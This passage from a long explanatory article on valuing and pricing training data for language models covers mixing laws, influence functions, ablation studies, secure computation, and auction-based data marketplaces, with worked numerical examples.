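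This change with size complicates pricing, and researchers disagree about how large it is. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the proxy method RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures mostly stays the same as models grow. The additive formula of Shukor and colleagues also assumes this, and it worked about as well as their more flexible version. Ye and colleagues say that rankings do change with model size and training length, so they extrapolate the losses to the target model size and training length before fitting the mixing law.

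*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) ran the most direct test. It trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of fitting curves across several sizes did no better for the same amount of computing. The ranking of collections often changed as the models grew, although some of those changes are hard to distinguish from random variation between runs.

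An 80% success rate helps a developer choose between two collections, but it is less useful for setting a price because the prediction only ranks them. Many of the tested collections also differed a great deal, whereas two news archives might be very similar.

At somewhat larger sizes, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that its mixtures beat the alternatives on models with up to 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active at a time. This supports using small runs to choose a mixture, but it doesn't show that small runs accurately predict a bundle's dollar value.

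### Most bundles are too small for the curves

Shukor and colleagues gave every source at least 10% of the tokens in the runs they used for fitting. A real bundle is usually much smaller. For example, a newspaper archive of a billion tokens makes up 0.01% of a training run of 10 trillion. At that share, the curve from the worked example gives an uplift of about 0.00006, or $6,500, which is hundreds of times smaller than the errors in the table above.

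A mixing law can estimate how much news in general is worth to a model, but not how much one newspaper is worth. The developer would still have to divide the value of news among the newspapers, which is difficult because their content overlaps.

The formulas also assume that the developer can draw unlimited fresh tokens from every source. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. Those are the sources a developer is most likely to pay for. A developer can repeat a small archive several times during training, but the formulas don't cover the effect of repetition.

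The choice of test can matter more than any of this. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data mixture. The models' scores ranged from 46% to 67% on the reading test BoolQ, but all four scored 65% on the language-understanding test WinoGrande. *Chameleon* compared its own mixture with one that Ye and colleagues had published. The model trained on the published mixture did better on code and scientific papers and worse on books and web pages, perhaps because Ye and colleagues had tuned that mixture for a different test collection.

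### Influence functions

A developer can use an influence function to estimate how an existing model's loss on some test text would change if the model also trained on a particular document. This requires no new training runs.

The calculation starts with two gradients. The gradient of the loss on the test text lists how much that loss would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. The gradient for the document lists the same thing for the loss on the document. If the two point the same way, then learning the document also reduces the loss on the test text. The developer corrects for curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as each parameter moves, and multiplies:

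influence = (test gradient) · (inverse of the curvature matrix) · (document gradient)

The curvature correction can make a document that looked useless look harmful. Take a model with two parameters, a test gradient of (2, 1) and curvatures of 4 and 1. A document with gradient (1, −2) scores 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0 without the correction, so it looks useless. With the correction it scores 2×1/4 + 1×(−2)/1 = −1.5, so it looks harmful. A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to invert, so every practical method approximates the correction.

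The mathematics also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores work anyway. They took a training set and removed every sentence with a certain property, such as containing "himself" or "herself", or being about a particular fact. They trained one model on the full set and another on the reduced set, to confirm that the first had learned the property from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether three kinds of influence function gave those sentences high scores.

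On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant to the test, but they often lacked the property itself. The results varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. The models were small, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents that stated a fact appeared among the 500 highest scores in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, keyword search was better than an influence method at finding such documents.

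*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) is more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues tested their scores by retraining their model 270 times, each time with a different group of sentences removed. They report that removing high-scoring sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But they warn that this test doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect, and their model had only 67 million parameters.

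Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all their gradients to the same length so that a few extreme documents wouldn't dominate. This is sensible for finding relevant sentences, but it discards the magnitudes needed to set a price, so nobody could add up the scores and convert them to a fall in loss.

Adding up the scores can give the wrong total for a bundle even if each score is perfect. In the earlier example of 1,000 books on 100 topics, a developer that scored each book against a model trained on none of them would give every book 0.001, for a total of 1.0, when the true figure for the collection is 0.1. Scoring each book against a model trained on all of them would give a total of about zero. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes to the training data, so they are poorly suited to a large bundle of overlapping documents.

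### Removing the bundle and retraining

Direct ablation means training one model with the bundle and another without it, then comparing them. Researchers use it to check the other methods, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. The Norwegian study of books and newspapers in the previous section was also a direct ablation. *DataDecide* includes versions of one collection with Reddit posts or code removed. Magnusson and colleagues released the models, so anyone should be able to look up the leave-one-out value of Reddit's posts in that collection at each of the 14 model sizes.

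Ablation requires no assumptions about curves or gradients, but its results are noisy. Two models trained on the same data will differ if their random starting points and data order differ. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between such runs could be as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy, even for models with a billion parameters. With that much noise, a developer would need about 128 runs with a bundle and 128 without it to be reasonably sure of a half-point gain in accuracy. If the standard deviation were half a point, the developer would need about eight of each.

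The result also depends on what replaces the bundle. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model of the same size the same number of tokens, so when they removed one source, they used more of the others. This comparison suits a developer with plenty of spare text. One that is running out of text would have to train on fewer tokens or repeat some, and would probably lose more by going without the bundle.

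No developer will repeat a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars just to price one archive. In practice, ablation means comparing small models and extrapolating the results to full scale, as with any other proxy run.

### A pricing formula tested on twelve examples

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, combined all these methods in a single pricing formula. They score each bundle on the quality of its text, its leave-one-out value in a proxy model, its influence and its Shapley value, and average the four into a number between 0 and 1. The price is then:

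price = base rate × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

where β sets how much quality counts.

Xu and colleagues ran very small tests, with 12 training examples each of general instructions, mathematics problems and code. They split each dozen into four "sources", so a bundle was three examples. Their proxy was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, rather than a language model. They call the experiment a smoke test, meaning a check that the system runs.

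The leave-one-out score had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the bundles' "realized utility", but Xu and colleagues computed both from the same proxy model, so the correlation only shows that the method is consistent with itself, as they acknowledge. Even the best source in each category had a slightly negative value, so the proxy did better without it. Because the formula rescales the values to give the best source a 1 on this part of the score, a buyer could pay the top premium for a bundle that made the model worse.

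Influence scores had a correlation of −0.93 with realized utility. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiny sample made the curvature estimates unreliable, but the sign of the scores may be a simpler explanation. Their formula defines influence as the change in loss when an example gets more weight, so a helpful example should have a negative score. If they did not reverse the sign before comparing, a correlation of −0.93 would mean that influence predicted utility well. The unreversed sign would also help explain why the combined score, which includes influence, did much worse than the leave-one-out score alone.

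To forecast the gain for a larger model, Xu and colleagues multiply every bundle's gain by the same factor, about 0.14 for a model 1,000 times larger. This keeps the bundles in the same order at every model size, but Magnusson and colleagues often saw one bundle overtake another as models grew.

Sellers could also raise their price by duplicating text. Xu and colleagues duplicated some noisy text and found that the combined score still ranked the best source first. But the price also depends on the number of tokens. If β is 1, a perfect bundle earns twice as much per token as a worthless one, so a seller offering three copies of a worthless text would earn more than the owner of a perfect bundle as long as one copy. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, and a buyer using this formula would have to do so before paying.

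### Who holds the estimate

Measuring uplift requires both the seller's data and the developer's, and each side normally keeps its own secret. A publisher could test its archive on models trained on public text, such as the Common Pile, but the archive may add far more to public text than to the developer's own collection.

Buyers usually test a sample of the data themselves. Zhang and Zhu studied this practice in China, mostly for medical data, in *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025). One of them worked at a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange, advised two AI start-ups, and conducted more than 30 interviews with buyers, sellers and intermediaries between 2022 and 2025. Buyers often asked for sample extracts before signing. They would then buy a small dataset to see whether it improved their model, and buy more if it did.

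The samples weren't enough to set the price, because buyers could learn little from them about rare cases, which the medical buyers wanted most. If a disease appears in one scan in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 scans has a 90% chance of containing no cases of it. Buyers therefore relied on the hospital's rank, and Zhang and Zhu say buyers "price the dataset by pricing the seller". An ordinary hospital with an unusually good archive would presumably be underpaid. The hospitals and other sellers often didn't know what their data was worth to a particular buyer either, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's used-car market.

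If the seller chooses the sample, it can send its best documents, so a careful buyer will want to draw the sample at random. A seller who knows the test can also add documents that resemble the test questions.

The clearest example of a large developer testing data before deciding whether to pay is Meta's trial of the LibGen books, but Meta had already downloaded the whole collection. Shukor and colleagues published a method for choosing the proportions in which to mix data a developer already holds. It would also work on samples of a new bundle, if the bundle were large enough.

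A seller can lose a lot if only the buyer has run the test. Suppose 20 publishers each own an archive. Ignoring overlap, ten of the archives are worth $10m each to a developer and the other ten are worth $6m each. Each publisher names one price, which the developer can accept or refuse.

| Who knows which archives are good | What the publishers ask | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $8m each, the average value | $160m |
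| Only the developer | $6m each | $120m |
| Everybody | $10m or $6m, according to value | $160m |

In the middle case, a publisher that asks $10m has a 50% chance of a sale and so earns $5m on average. It does better to ask $6m, which makes a sale certain. The developer gets each of the ten good archives for $4m less than it is worth. If the developer has room for only ten archives, it will buy the good ones at $6m each, and the other publishers will sell nothing.

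Having several informed developers wouldn't necessarily fix this. A publisher can sell the same archive to all of them, so they have no reason to outbid each other unless the contract is exclusive. But a publisher can learn from experience and ask for a higher price when a developer renews.

By this reasoning, a publisher should refuse to provide a sample unless it will see the results. The developer might then refuse to buy, particularly if it has other sources.

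Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, propose a way for both sides to get the test result without either seeing the other's data. They compare it with two ordinary methods. A seller that runs the test itself can exaggerate the result, and one that hands over its data for testing runs into Arrow's problem. A broker could run the test, as in the marketplace in the next section, but the two sides would have to find one they both trust.

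Their alternative is secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties calculate together while keeping their inputs secret. Each party splits its numbers into random pieces. For example, it might split 7 into 12 and −5 and give the other party only the −5, which reveals nothing about the 7. The parties calculate with the pieces and combine them only at the end, so they learn only the final figure. The protocol includes checks that catch a party that departs from the agreed calculation.

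The seller could still cheat by testing a good dataset and delivering a bad one. Peng and colleagues prevent this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The protocol computes the hash during the test, and the buyer can compare it with the hash of the delivered data. Checking every record takes time in proportion to the size of the dataset, so they also offer a faster version that checks a random sample.

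They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions and when the seller posts one price, both sides benefit from knowing the result before the sale, and the buyer never pays more than the data is worth to it. As in the example of the 20 publishers, a seller that knows the result can charge the full value, so a developer that can already get samples may do better by refusing to take part. A developer that would otherwise have to buy without knowing the result has more reason to agree.

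Secure computation is also much slower than ordinary computation. To divide value among several sellers, Peng and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each item by its most similar examples and needs no training. Training even a small language model securely would take far more computation, and a proxy forecast needs dozens of such models. The protocol guarantees that both sides see the correct result of the test they chose, but not that a small test will accurately forecast what the bundle will do for a large model.

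## Bidding for accuracy in the Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar marketplace

A buyer may know what better predictions are worth to it even if it can't forecast how much a bundle will improve them. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) therefore proposes a marketplace where buyers bid for accuracy rather than for datasets. A platform trains a model on the sellers' data, measures the improvement and charges for it, so nobody needs a forecast before the sale.

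Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar's running example is a logistics company that wants to predict demand for its stock. Shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors. Some of those counts would improve the company's predictions, but it can't tell which ones, particularly as they overlap. It does know what bad predictions cost, so it can offer, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in accuracy.

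An ordinary auction wouldn't work in this marketplace because the platform can give every bidder a copy of the same data. When a website auctions an advertising slot, only one advertiser can have it, so the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Data buyers aren't competing for anything scarce, so the platform has to set prices another way.

### How a sale works

The sellers and their data stay fixed, and buyers arrive one at a time. Each sale has six steps:

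1. The platform sets a price per unit of accuracy before it sees the buyer's bid.
2. The buyer submits a prediction task, such as its past demand figures, and a bid, which is the most it will pay per unit of accuracy.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the platform uses all the sellers' data as it is. If the bid is lower, the platform degrades the data, and the lower the bid, the more it degrades them.
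4. The platform trains a model on the data and measures the gain in accuracy on a held-out part of the buyer's task.
5. The buyer receives the predictions and pays for the gain.
6. The platform divides the payment among the sellers and updates the price for the next buyer.

The platform can degrade numerical data by adding random noise in proportion to how far the bid falls below the price. For binary data, it can keep each entry with probability equal to the bid divided by the price and blank out the rest, so a buyer who bids 60% of the price gets about 60% of the entries.

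Buyers receive only predictions from a model trained on the sellers' data. This avoids Arrow's problem, since buyers cannot copy the data, although the sellers have to trust the platform. The platform also sets one price for accuracy instead of a price for each dataset. With separate prices, the number of possible price combinations would grow exponentially with the number of sellers, and no practical method could find the best one.

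### What the buyer pays

The payment rule comes from the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions:

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

Here b is the bid, and G(z) is the gain in accuracy the buyer would get by bidding z. The first term is the value of the gain at the buyer's bid. The integral is a discount that adds up the gains the buyer would have received at every lower bid.

Suppose the price is $10,000 a point, and the gain rises in a straight line from zero at a bid of zero to 4 points at a bid of $10,000. Higher bids also get 4 points. The discount on any bid up to $10,000 is then half the bid times the gain, which is the area of the triangle under the line up to that bid.

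| Bid per point | Gain | Bid × gain | Discount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1 point | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $5,000 | 2 points | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 4 points | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $15,000 | 4 points | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

A buyer gains the most by bidding what a point of accuracy is worth to it. If a point is worth $5,000, a bid of $5,000 gets the buyer $10,000 worth of accuracy for $5,000, a gain of $5,000. A bid of $10,000 gets it $20,000 worth for $20,000, so it gains nothing. A bid of $2,500 gets it $5,000 worth for $1,250, a gain of $3,750.

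This works because a buyer that raises its bid slightly above z gets a little more accuracy and pays z per point for it. The buyer should therefore raise its bid until z equals the true value it places on a point of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is the buyer's best strategy under this rule as long as a higher bid never gets less accuracy. If a higher bid sometimes gets less, no payment rule can make truthful bidding the best strategy.

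Nobody pays the $10,000 price. A buyer that bids $10,000 or more pays an average of $5,000 a point.

Diminishing returns make the payments even lower. Suppose half of the data brings about 70% of the gain, as it would if the gain rose with the square root of the bid. The $5,000 bidder would get 2.8 points for about $4,700, and the $10,000 bidder would pay about $13,300 instead of $20,000, because its discount grows with the gain that lower bidders get. Language models show strongly diminishing returns to data, so a platform that degraded text by leaving some of it out would probably collect little. It could degrade the text more harshly, but Agarwal and colleagues leave open the question of how best to degrade data.

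Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, use a simpler version with a reserve price, meaning a minimum bid. A buyer that bids at least the reserve gets all the data and pays the reserve times the gain, while a buyer that bids less gets nothing. This rule is also truthful. In the example above, a $10,000 reserve would collect $40,000, all from the $10,000 bidder, compared with $25,000 from the two bidders under the original rule. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single take-it-or-leave-it price is best in simpler markets, but point out that it may not be when buyers have different tasks and different datasets help with each.

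The platform must know the gain at every lower bid to calculate the discount in the Myerson formula, so it would have to train several more models on more heavily degraded data for each sale. This takes little compute for a demand forecast but a lot for a large language model.

Buyers could also cheat by misreporting their prediction task, which the proof of honesty assumes they report accurately. A buyer could scramble half of the answers in the held-out data, and no model could then improve predictions for that half. The measured gain would fall from 4 points to about 2, halving the payment, while the real predictions stayed just as good.

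### Learning the price from bids

The platform doesn't know in advance what buyers will pay, so it learns to set prices with the multiplicative weights method. It gives each candidate price a starting weight of 1 and picks one at random for each buyer, with probability proportional to its weight. After the sale, it calculates what each candidate would have earned from that buyer and raises the weights of those that would have earned more.

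Suppose the candidate prices are $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000, and a buyer bids $10,000. With the straight-line gain, they would have earned $10,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The platform divides each figure by the highest possible payment, here $80,000 (a bid of $20,000 times 4 points), which gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, it multiplies the weights by 1.0125, 1.025 and 1.0125. The chance that the next buyer faces the $10,000 price rises from 33.3% to 33.6%, and reaches about 63% after 100 identical buyers.

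Agarwal and colleagues prove that, as the number of buyers grows, the platform's average revenue catches up with what the best single price would have earned, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. However, this guarantee is weak in small markets. With ten candidate prices, the proof limits the average shortfall to about 3% of the highest possible payment after 10,000 buyers, but only to 68% after 20. Under the straight-line gain, no buyer pays more than half of the highest possible payment, so a limit of 68% guarantees nothing. The number of developers that might license a large news archive is much closer to 20 than to 10,000.

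*Learn then Decide* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to learn from fewer bids. The seller runs one auction and then posts a fixed price. In the auction, the seller splits the bidders into two groups at random, estimates from each group's bids what buyers are willing to pay, and uses that estimate to set the price for the other group, so no bidder can lower its own price by bidding less. Later buyers face the higher of the two prices, so nobody gains by skipping the auction. When the seller can also use bids from earlier sales of similar data, the shortfall in revenue shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of bids, which is faster than with earlier methods.

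With ten developers, though, each price still depends on five bids. Suppose those bids are $2m, $3m, $5m, $8m and $9m. A price of $8m earns the most, $16m from two buyers. If the $8m bidder had bid $7m, the best price would be $5m, which earns $15m from three. A $1m change in one bid therefore moves the price by $3m. Gao and colleagues smooth the bids to reduce such jumps, but smoothing adds no information beyond the five bids.

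*Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies past auctions with a reserve price, in which buyers who valued the item below the reserve submitted no bid. The seller knows how many buyers stayed out but not whether they would have paid slightly less or much less than the reserve, so it can't tell whether a lower reserve would earn more. The 2019 marketplace avoids this problem because it sells degraded data to low bidders, which gives them a reason to bid.

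### Sellers who list the same data twice

The platform divides each payment among sellers by Shapley value, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate from a random sample of the orders in which sellers could arrive. For 20 sellers, by standard statistical bounds, about 1,300 orders should be enough to estimate every seller's share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Each order requires 20 training runs, and the total of about 27,000 is feasible for small forecasting models but not for language models.

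Shapley values also reward copying. If sellers A and B have identical data, each gets half of the payment. If A lists its data a second time under another name, the platform pays each of the three identical listings a third, so A gets two thirds. The copy doesn't improve the model, and A's extra money comes out of B's share.

Copying brings an even larger proportional gain in a crowded market. With 100 identical sellers, a second listing raises a seller's share from 1% to 1.98%. Copying also works when the data only partly overlap. In the earlier example of two news archives, A's Shapley value was $7m and B's was $5m. If A listed its archive twice, A would get $8m and B $4m. A seller whose data overlap with nobody else's gains nothing, because its two listings split the same amount.

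Agarwal and colleagues respond with a discount for similarity:

payment share = Shapley share × exp(−λ × total similarity to the other listings)

Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for an exact copy, and λ sets how steep the discount is. In the paper's proof, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so each exact copy elsewhere in the market halves a listing's payment. The table shows what happens to a $20,000 payment when A and B have identical data.

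| | A gets | B gets | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, one listing each | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| No discount, A lists twice | $13,333 | $6,667 | $0 |
| Discount, one listing each | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Discount, A lists twice | $3,333 | $1,667 | $15,000 |

With the discount, A loses money by copying, but A and B also lose half their income when neither has copied anything. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable if the platform doesn't know who the sellers are. The platform can't distinguish A's second listing from an honest third seller with the same data, so it must either reward copying or pay out less than it collects. Any discount that removes the gain from copying must at least halve the payment per listing when one exact copy appears.

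The similarity discount could take nearly all of an honest seller's revenue in a market for news. Suppose 20 publishers list archives, and each pair has a similarity of 0.3. Each archive's total similarity to the other 19 is 5.7, and the discount leaves it with 1.9% of its Shapley share. The publishers could avoid the discount by merging their archives into a single listing, with no similar listings left, and dividing the money among themselves. The rule therefore gives sellers an incentive to license collectively, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't design it to do so.

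The discount also lets sellers hurt each other. In the last row of the table, A gives up $1,667 and costs B $3,333. If B leaves the market as a result, A can delete its second listing and collect the full $20,000.

The discount also might not stop a careful copier. The proof covers only exact copies, so a seller might disguise a copy by adding noise or, with text, by having a language model paraphrase it. If the similarity measure missed the resemblance, the disguised copy would keep its full third of the $20,000 and A's original listing would keep half of its third, so A would get $10,000 instead of $5,000. A platform that checked its sellers' identities could catch simple cases without any discount, unless sellers listed through relatives or subsidiaries.

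### Maximum revenue and fair pay

In the 2019 design, every sale uses all the sellers' data. A platform could instead choose which datasets to sell to each buyer. *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury, 2026) shows that this choice can matter a great deal to sellers even if it doesn't affect revenue. Suppose two archives are equally good substitutes and a buyer will pay $10m for either one or for both together. The platform earns $10m in each case, but if it provides both, the owners get $5m each, and if it provides only one, that owner gets $10m and the other gets nothing.

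Joseph and colleagues propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment and maximising revenue subject to that. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even when all buyers are alike and all sellers have the same minimum, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their fast approximate method achieves both the revenue and the minimum payments to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of sellers. For 1,000 sellers, that logarithm is about 7, so a seller with a guaranteed minimum of $700 might get only about $100, or less once the method's other constants are included. This is the worst case, and the method may do much better in typical markets.

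The result also requires that each extra dataset adds less than the one before, which seems reasonable for overlapping archives. But it takes the minimum payments as given, and sellers would want to overstate theirs. Joseph and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

A fair split of revenue won't keep sellers in the market if it doesn't cover their costs. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers already have their data as a by-product of their business. Chaintreau and colleagues let sellers decide how much data to produce. They find that a small market may never form if the platform also requires balanced data, such as equal amounts from different demographic groups. In a large and growing market, the cost of that requirement becomes a negligible share of the total benefit.

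### AI developers as buyers

A logistics company fits the 2019 design well, because it has one prediction task and a fairly clear cost for each error. A company building a large language model differs in several ways.

The developer probably doesn't value every point of accuracy equally. Suppose it needs all 4 points to overtake a competitor, which would be worth $40,000, and anything less is worthless. If the price is $10,000, it can bid $10,000, pay $20,000 and come out $20,000 ahead. But if the price is $20,000, the same bid gets it 2 useless points for $10,000. This developer therefore needs to know the price before bidding, unlike the honest bidders in the 2019 design.

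Agarwal and colleagues suggest building such curves into the measure of gain. For example, a model that guesses yes or no at random is right half the time, so the platform can count 50% accuracy as zero gain. This is easy when everybody agrees on the curve, but a developer's curve is private, and the developer might misreport it. Myerson's formula gives buyers a reason to report a single number truthfully, but Agarwal and colleagues note that extensions to several numbers are very limited.

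Developers also want the data, or a model trained on them, rather than a set of predictions. If the platform handed over the data, the developer could reuse them for any purpose after paying for one measured gain, so it would choose a test on which the data helped very little. If the platform trained the model, the developer would have to share the rest of its training data and its methods, which it normally keeps secret.

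Han, Esmaeili and colleagues (2025), in *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed an auction that delivers the data itself. It sells documents for grounding, so there is no training run to measure, and they estimate a buyer's value by coverage instead. A document counts as covered if the buyer has it or has another one similar enough to replace it. Each document has a weight for how much the buyer cares about its topic. The buyer's value is the total weight of the covered documents times a private number, which the buyer bids.

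Han and colleagues let each document go to only one buyer, because a seller can then trace a leak more easily and buyers may pay more for something their competitors don't have. This exclusivity makes the allocation NP-hard even with two bidders, but their practical method is guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible total value.

At first, that method broke the condition for honest bidding, because a buyer that raised its bid could end up with less coverage. A step called data burning fixes this by discarding some of the allocated data so that expected coverage never falls as the bid rises. The fix doesn't weaken the 63% guarantee. It does rely on the seller knowing each developer's topic weights and how close a document must be to count as covered, so only the overall value stays private. Han and colleagues think the seller could estimate the weights from the developer's specialty,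 and the required closeness by querying an existing AI product.

Another difference is that developers come back, whereas the 2019 design assumes that each buyer makes one purchase and leaves, with no reason to care about later prices. Suppose a developer values a point of accuracy at $10,000 and faces a price of $10,000. Bidding honestly leaves it $20,000 better off, and bidding $5,000 leaves it only $15,000 better off. But the low bid also raises the weight of the $5,000 price relative to the others. If that price came up at its next purchase, the developer would be $30,000 better off from that purchase.

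When the platform learns as slowly as in the earlier example, one low bid hardly changes the weights, so the $5,000 sacrifice would be wasted. A platform with only 20 buyers would have to learn faster, so each bid would affect the price more, which makes small markets easier to manipulate. Gao and colleagues' method prevents buyers from influencing their own price within one sale, but when a seller pools bids from earlier sales, a returning developer would again have a reason to bid low.

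The developer's outside option limits the price in this marketplace, just as it does in a private negotiation. A developer that could scrape the data at an expected legal cost of $12,000 wouldn't pay the platform $20,000.

### When rivals want the same data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar acknowledged that their design ignores competition between buyers. A hedge fund, for example, would pay extra to be the only one with a dataset. In *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (2020), Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues added the harm that buyers suffer when rivals also get the data, which economists call a negative externality. In their model, each buyer values its own accuracy and suffers a loss in proportion to each rival's accuracy.

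The auction that maximises the buyers' total benefit then gives a buyer all the data if the data is worth at least as much to it as the harm to its rivals, and otherwise gives it none. The buyer pays the smallest bid that would have won it the data, plus the smallest amount it would have had to report to keep the data from any rival it blocked. In the example below, an archive is worth $10m to developer X and $6m to developer Y.

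| Harm to X if Y gets it | Harm to Y if X gets it | Who gets it | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Both | $0 | $0 |
| $8m | $7m | X only | $13m | $0 |
| $8m | $12m | Nobody | $6m | $10m |

In the second row, X pays $7m because its purchase harms Y by that amount, and another $6m because it stops a sale worth $6m to Y. The total is $13m for an archive worth $10m to X. That leaves X $3m worse off than if the archive had never gone on sale, but if X stayed out of the auction, Y would get the archive and X would lose $8m.

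In the third row, the seller collects $16m and delivers nothing, because each developer pays to stop the other from getting the archive. The uplift is the same in all three rows, but the total payment rises from zero to $16m as rivalry increases.

The first row shows a weakness of this version. Buyers that don't harm each other pay nothing, so the seller earns nothing, as the blog post *a simple data auction* (2023) points out. A seller that wants revenue would use a version with higher thresholds, based on what it expects buyers to be willing to pay. Agarwal and colleagues show that rivalry between buyers raises the seller's maximum revenue in that version too, even if fewer buyers get the data.

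These auctions require buyers to know and report how much a rival's purchase would hurt them, which a developer might find even harder to estimate than its own gain. The seller must also credibly threaten to sell to the rival, and a competition authority might object to a firm paying a supplier not to serve its competitors. *Auctions of digital goods with externalities* (Rui, 2020) extended the approach to several datasets at once, but assumed that a buyer's values for them add up, which would be false for overlapping archives.

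Sellers may also be unable to keep a promise of exclusivity. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, model a monopoly data seller that can't commit to limiting future sales. Once it has sold one copy, it has an incentive to sell another to the buyer's competitor. A contract might not stop it, because the seller could rename the data or add a little noise and claim it is a different product. Buyers expect this and pay less from the start.

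Subscriptions recover much of the lost revenue in their model, because buyers pay each period for what the data are worth at the time, so a seller that sells too many copies reduces its own later income. Liu and colleagues collected details of over 3,000 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace. More than 80% were available by subscription and 64% for a one-time fee, and many offered both. A subscription probably protects sellers less when the buyer is training a model, since the model keeps what it learned after the subscription ends.

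Exclusivity has a limit even when the seller can enforce it. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) studies a seller that recommends an action to each of several competing buyers. To make one buyer's information as valuable as possible, the seller would like to mislead the others. But buyers can ignore its advice, so it can't leave them worse informed than they already were. A platform that sells predictions has the same limit, because if it degraded the data until its predictions were worse than a buyer's own, the buyer would discard them.

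Rivalry can also make buyers worse off as a group. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, describe a market with fixed prices in which each buyer picks the dataset that is best for itself. In their worst case, each buyer gains 1 from its favourite dataset and loses 1 in total from its rivals' choices, so every buyer ends up with nothing. If they had all chosen slightly less useful datasets that harmed nobody, each would have kept almost the whole gain. Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge each buyer for the harm it causes, minus the harm it suffers, so that the charges add up to zero across buyers. If the platform imposes the full charge and estimates the harm accurately, the buyers' own choices give the best total result.

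### Whether anyone has run such an auction

Nobody appears to have sold real training data this way. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proved theorems about their marketplace but didn't build it. Han and colleagues tested their auction on collections of images and text, and Gao and colleagues tested theirs on simulated buyers and on bids from an American auction of radio spectrum. Those bids came from real companies, but unlike data, the spectrum they were bidding for could go to only one company. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) lists about a dozen other auction designs for data, most of them meant to get bidders to bid honestly.

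Hossain and Chen wrote in 2023 that real data markets had not adopted mechanisms of this kind. They attribute this to the requirement that buyers report values, since a buyer often doesn't know what data are worth until it has trained on them. The 2019 design partly addresses this problem by asking buyers for the value of accuracy instead, which helps only buyers that know that value. On platforms such as Snowflake's marketplace and Amazon's AWS Data Exchange, sellers post prices and buyers choose what they want. According to Gao and colleagues, transactions on these platforms also often involve long negotiations.

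The design seems most practical for the businesses that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar had in mind, such as electricity companies forecasting demand and retailers predicting which customers will leave. There are many such businesses, their models take little compute to train repeatedly, and they can put a price on a forecasting error.

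## Markets that pay for lower forecast error

Wind farm operators usually have to state in advance how much electricity they will deliver in a given hour, and they pay a penalty for delivering more or less. Measurements from nearby farms can reduce the penalty by improving the forecast, because wind that has just reached one farm may reach the next within the hour. But the operators compete in the same electricity market and have little reason to share data for free.

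### Paying for a share of the error reduction

Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2021), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, designed a market for this situation. A farm that wants better forecasts posts the task on a platform and states what a unit of lower error is worth to it. Other farms send data to the platform, which doesn't pass the data on to the buyer. The platform fits one forecasting model to the buyer's own data and another to everybody's, and the buyer pays each supplier:

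payment = T × (L₀ − L₁) × φ × ψ

Here T is the number of hours of data, L₀ is the average loss with only the buyer's data, and L₁ is the average loss with everybody's data. The buyer states an hourly value of φ for each unit of reduction in loss, and ψ is the supplier's Shapley share of the improvement.

In one simulation with 10,000 time steps, outside data cut the loss from 1.191 to 0.087. The buyer had offered €0.10 per time step for each unit of loss reduction (φ), so it paid 10,000 × 1.104 × €0.10 = €1,104. One supplier received 22.7% of this, or €251, and the other received €853.

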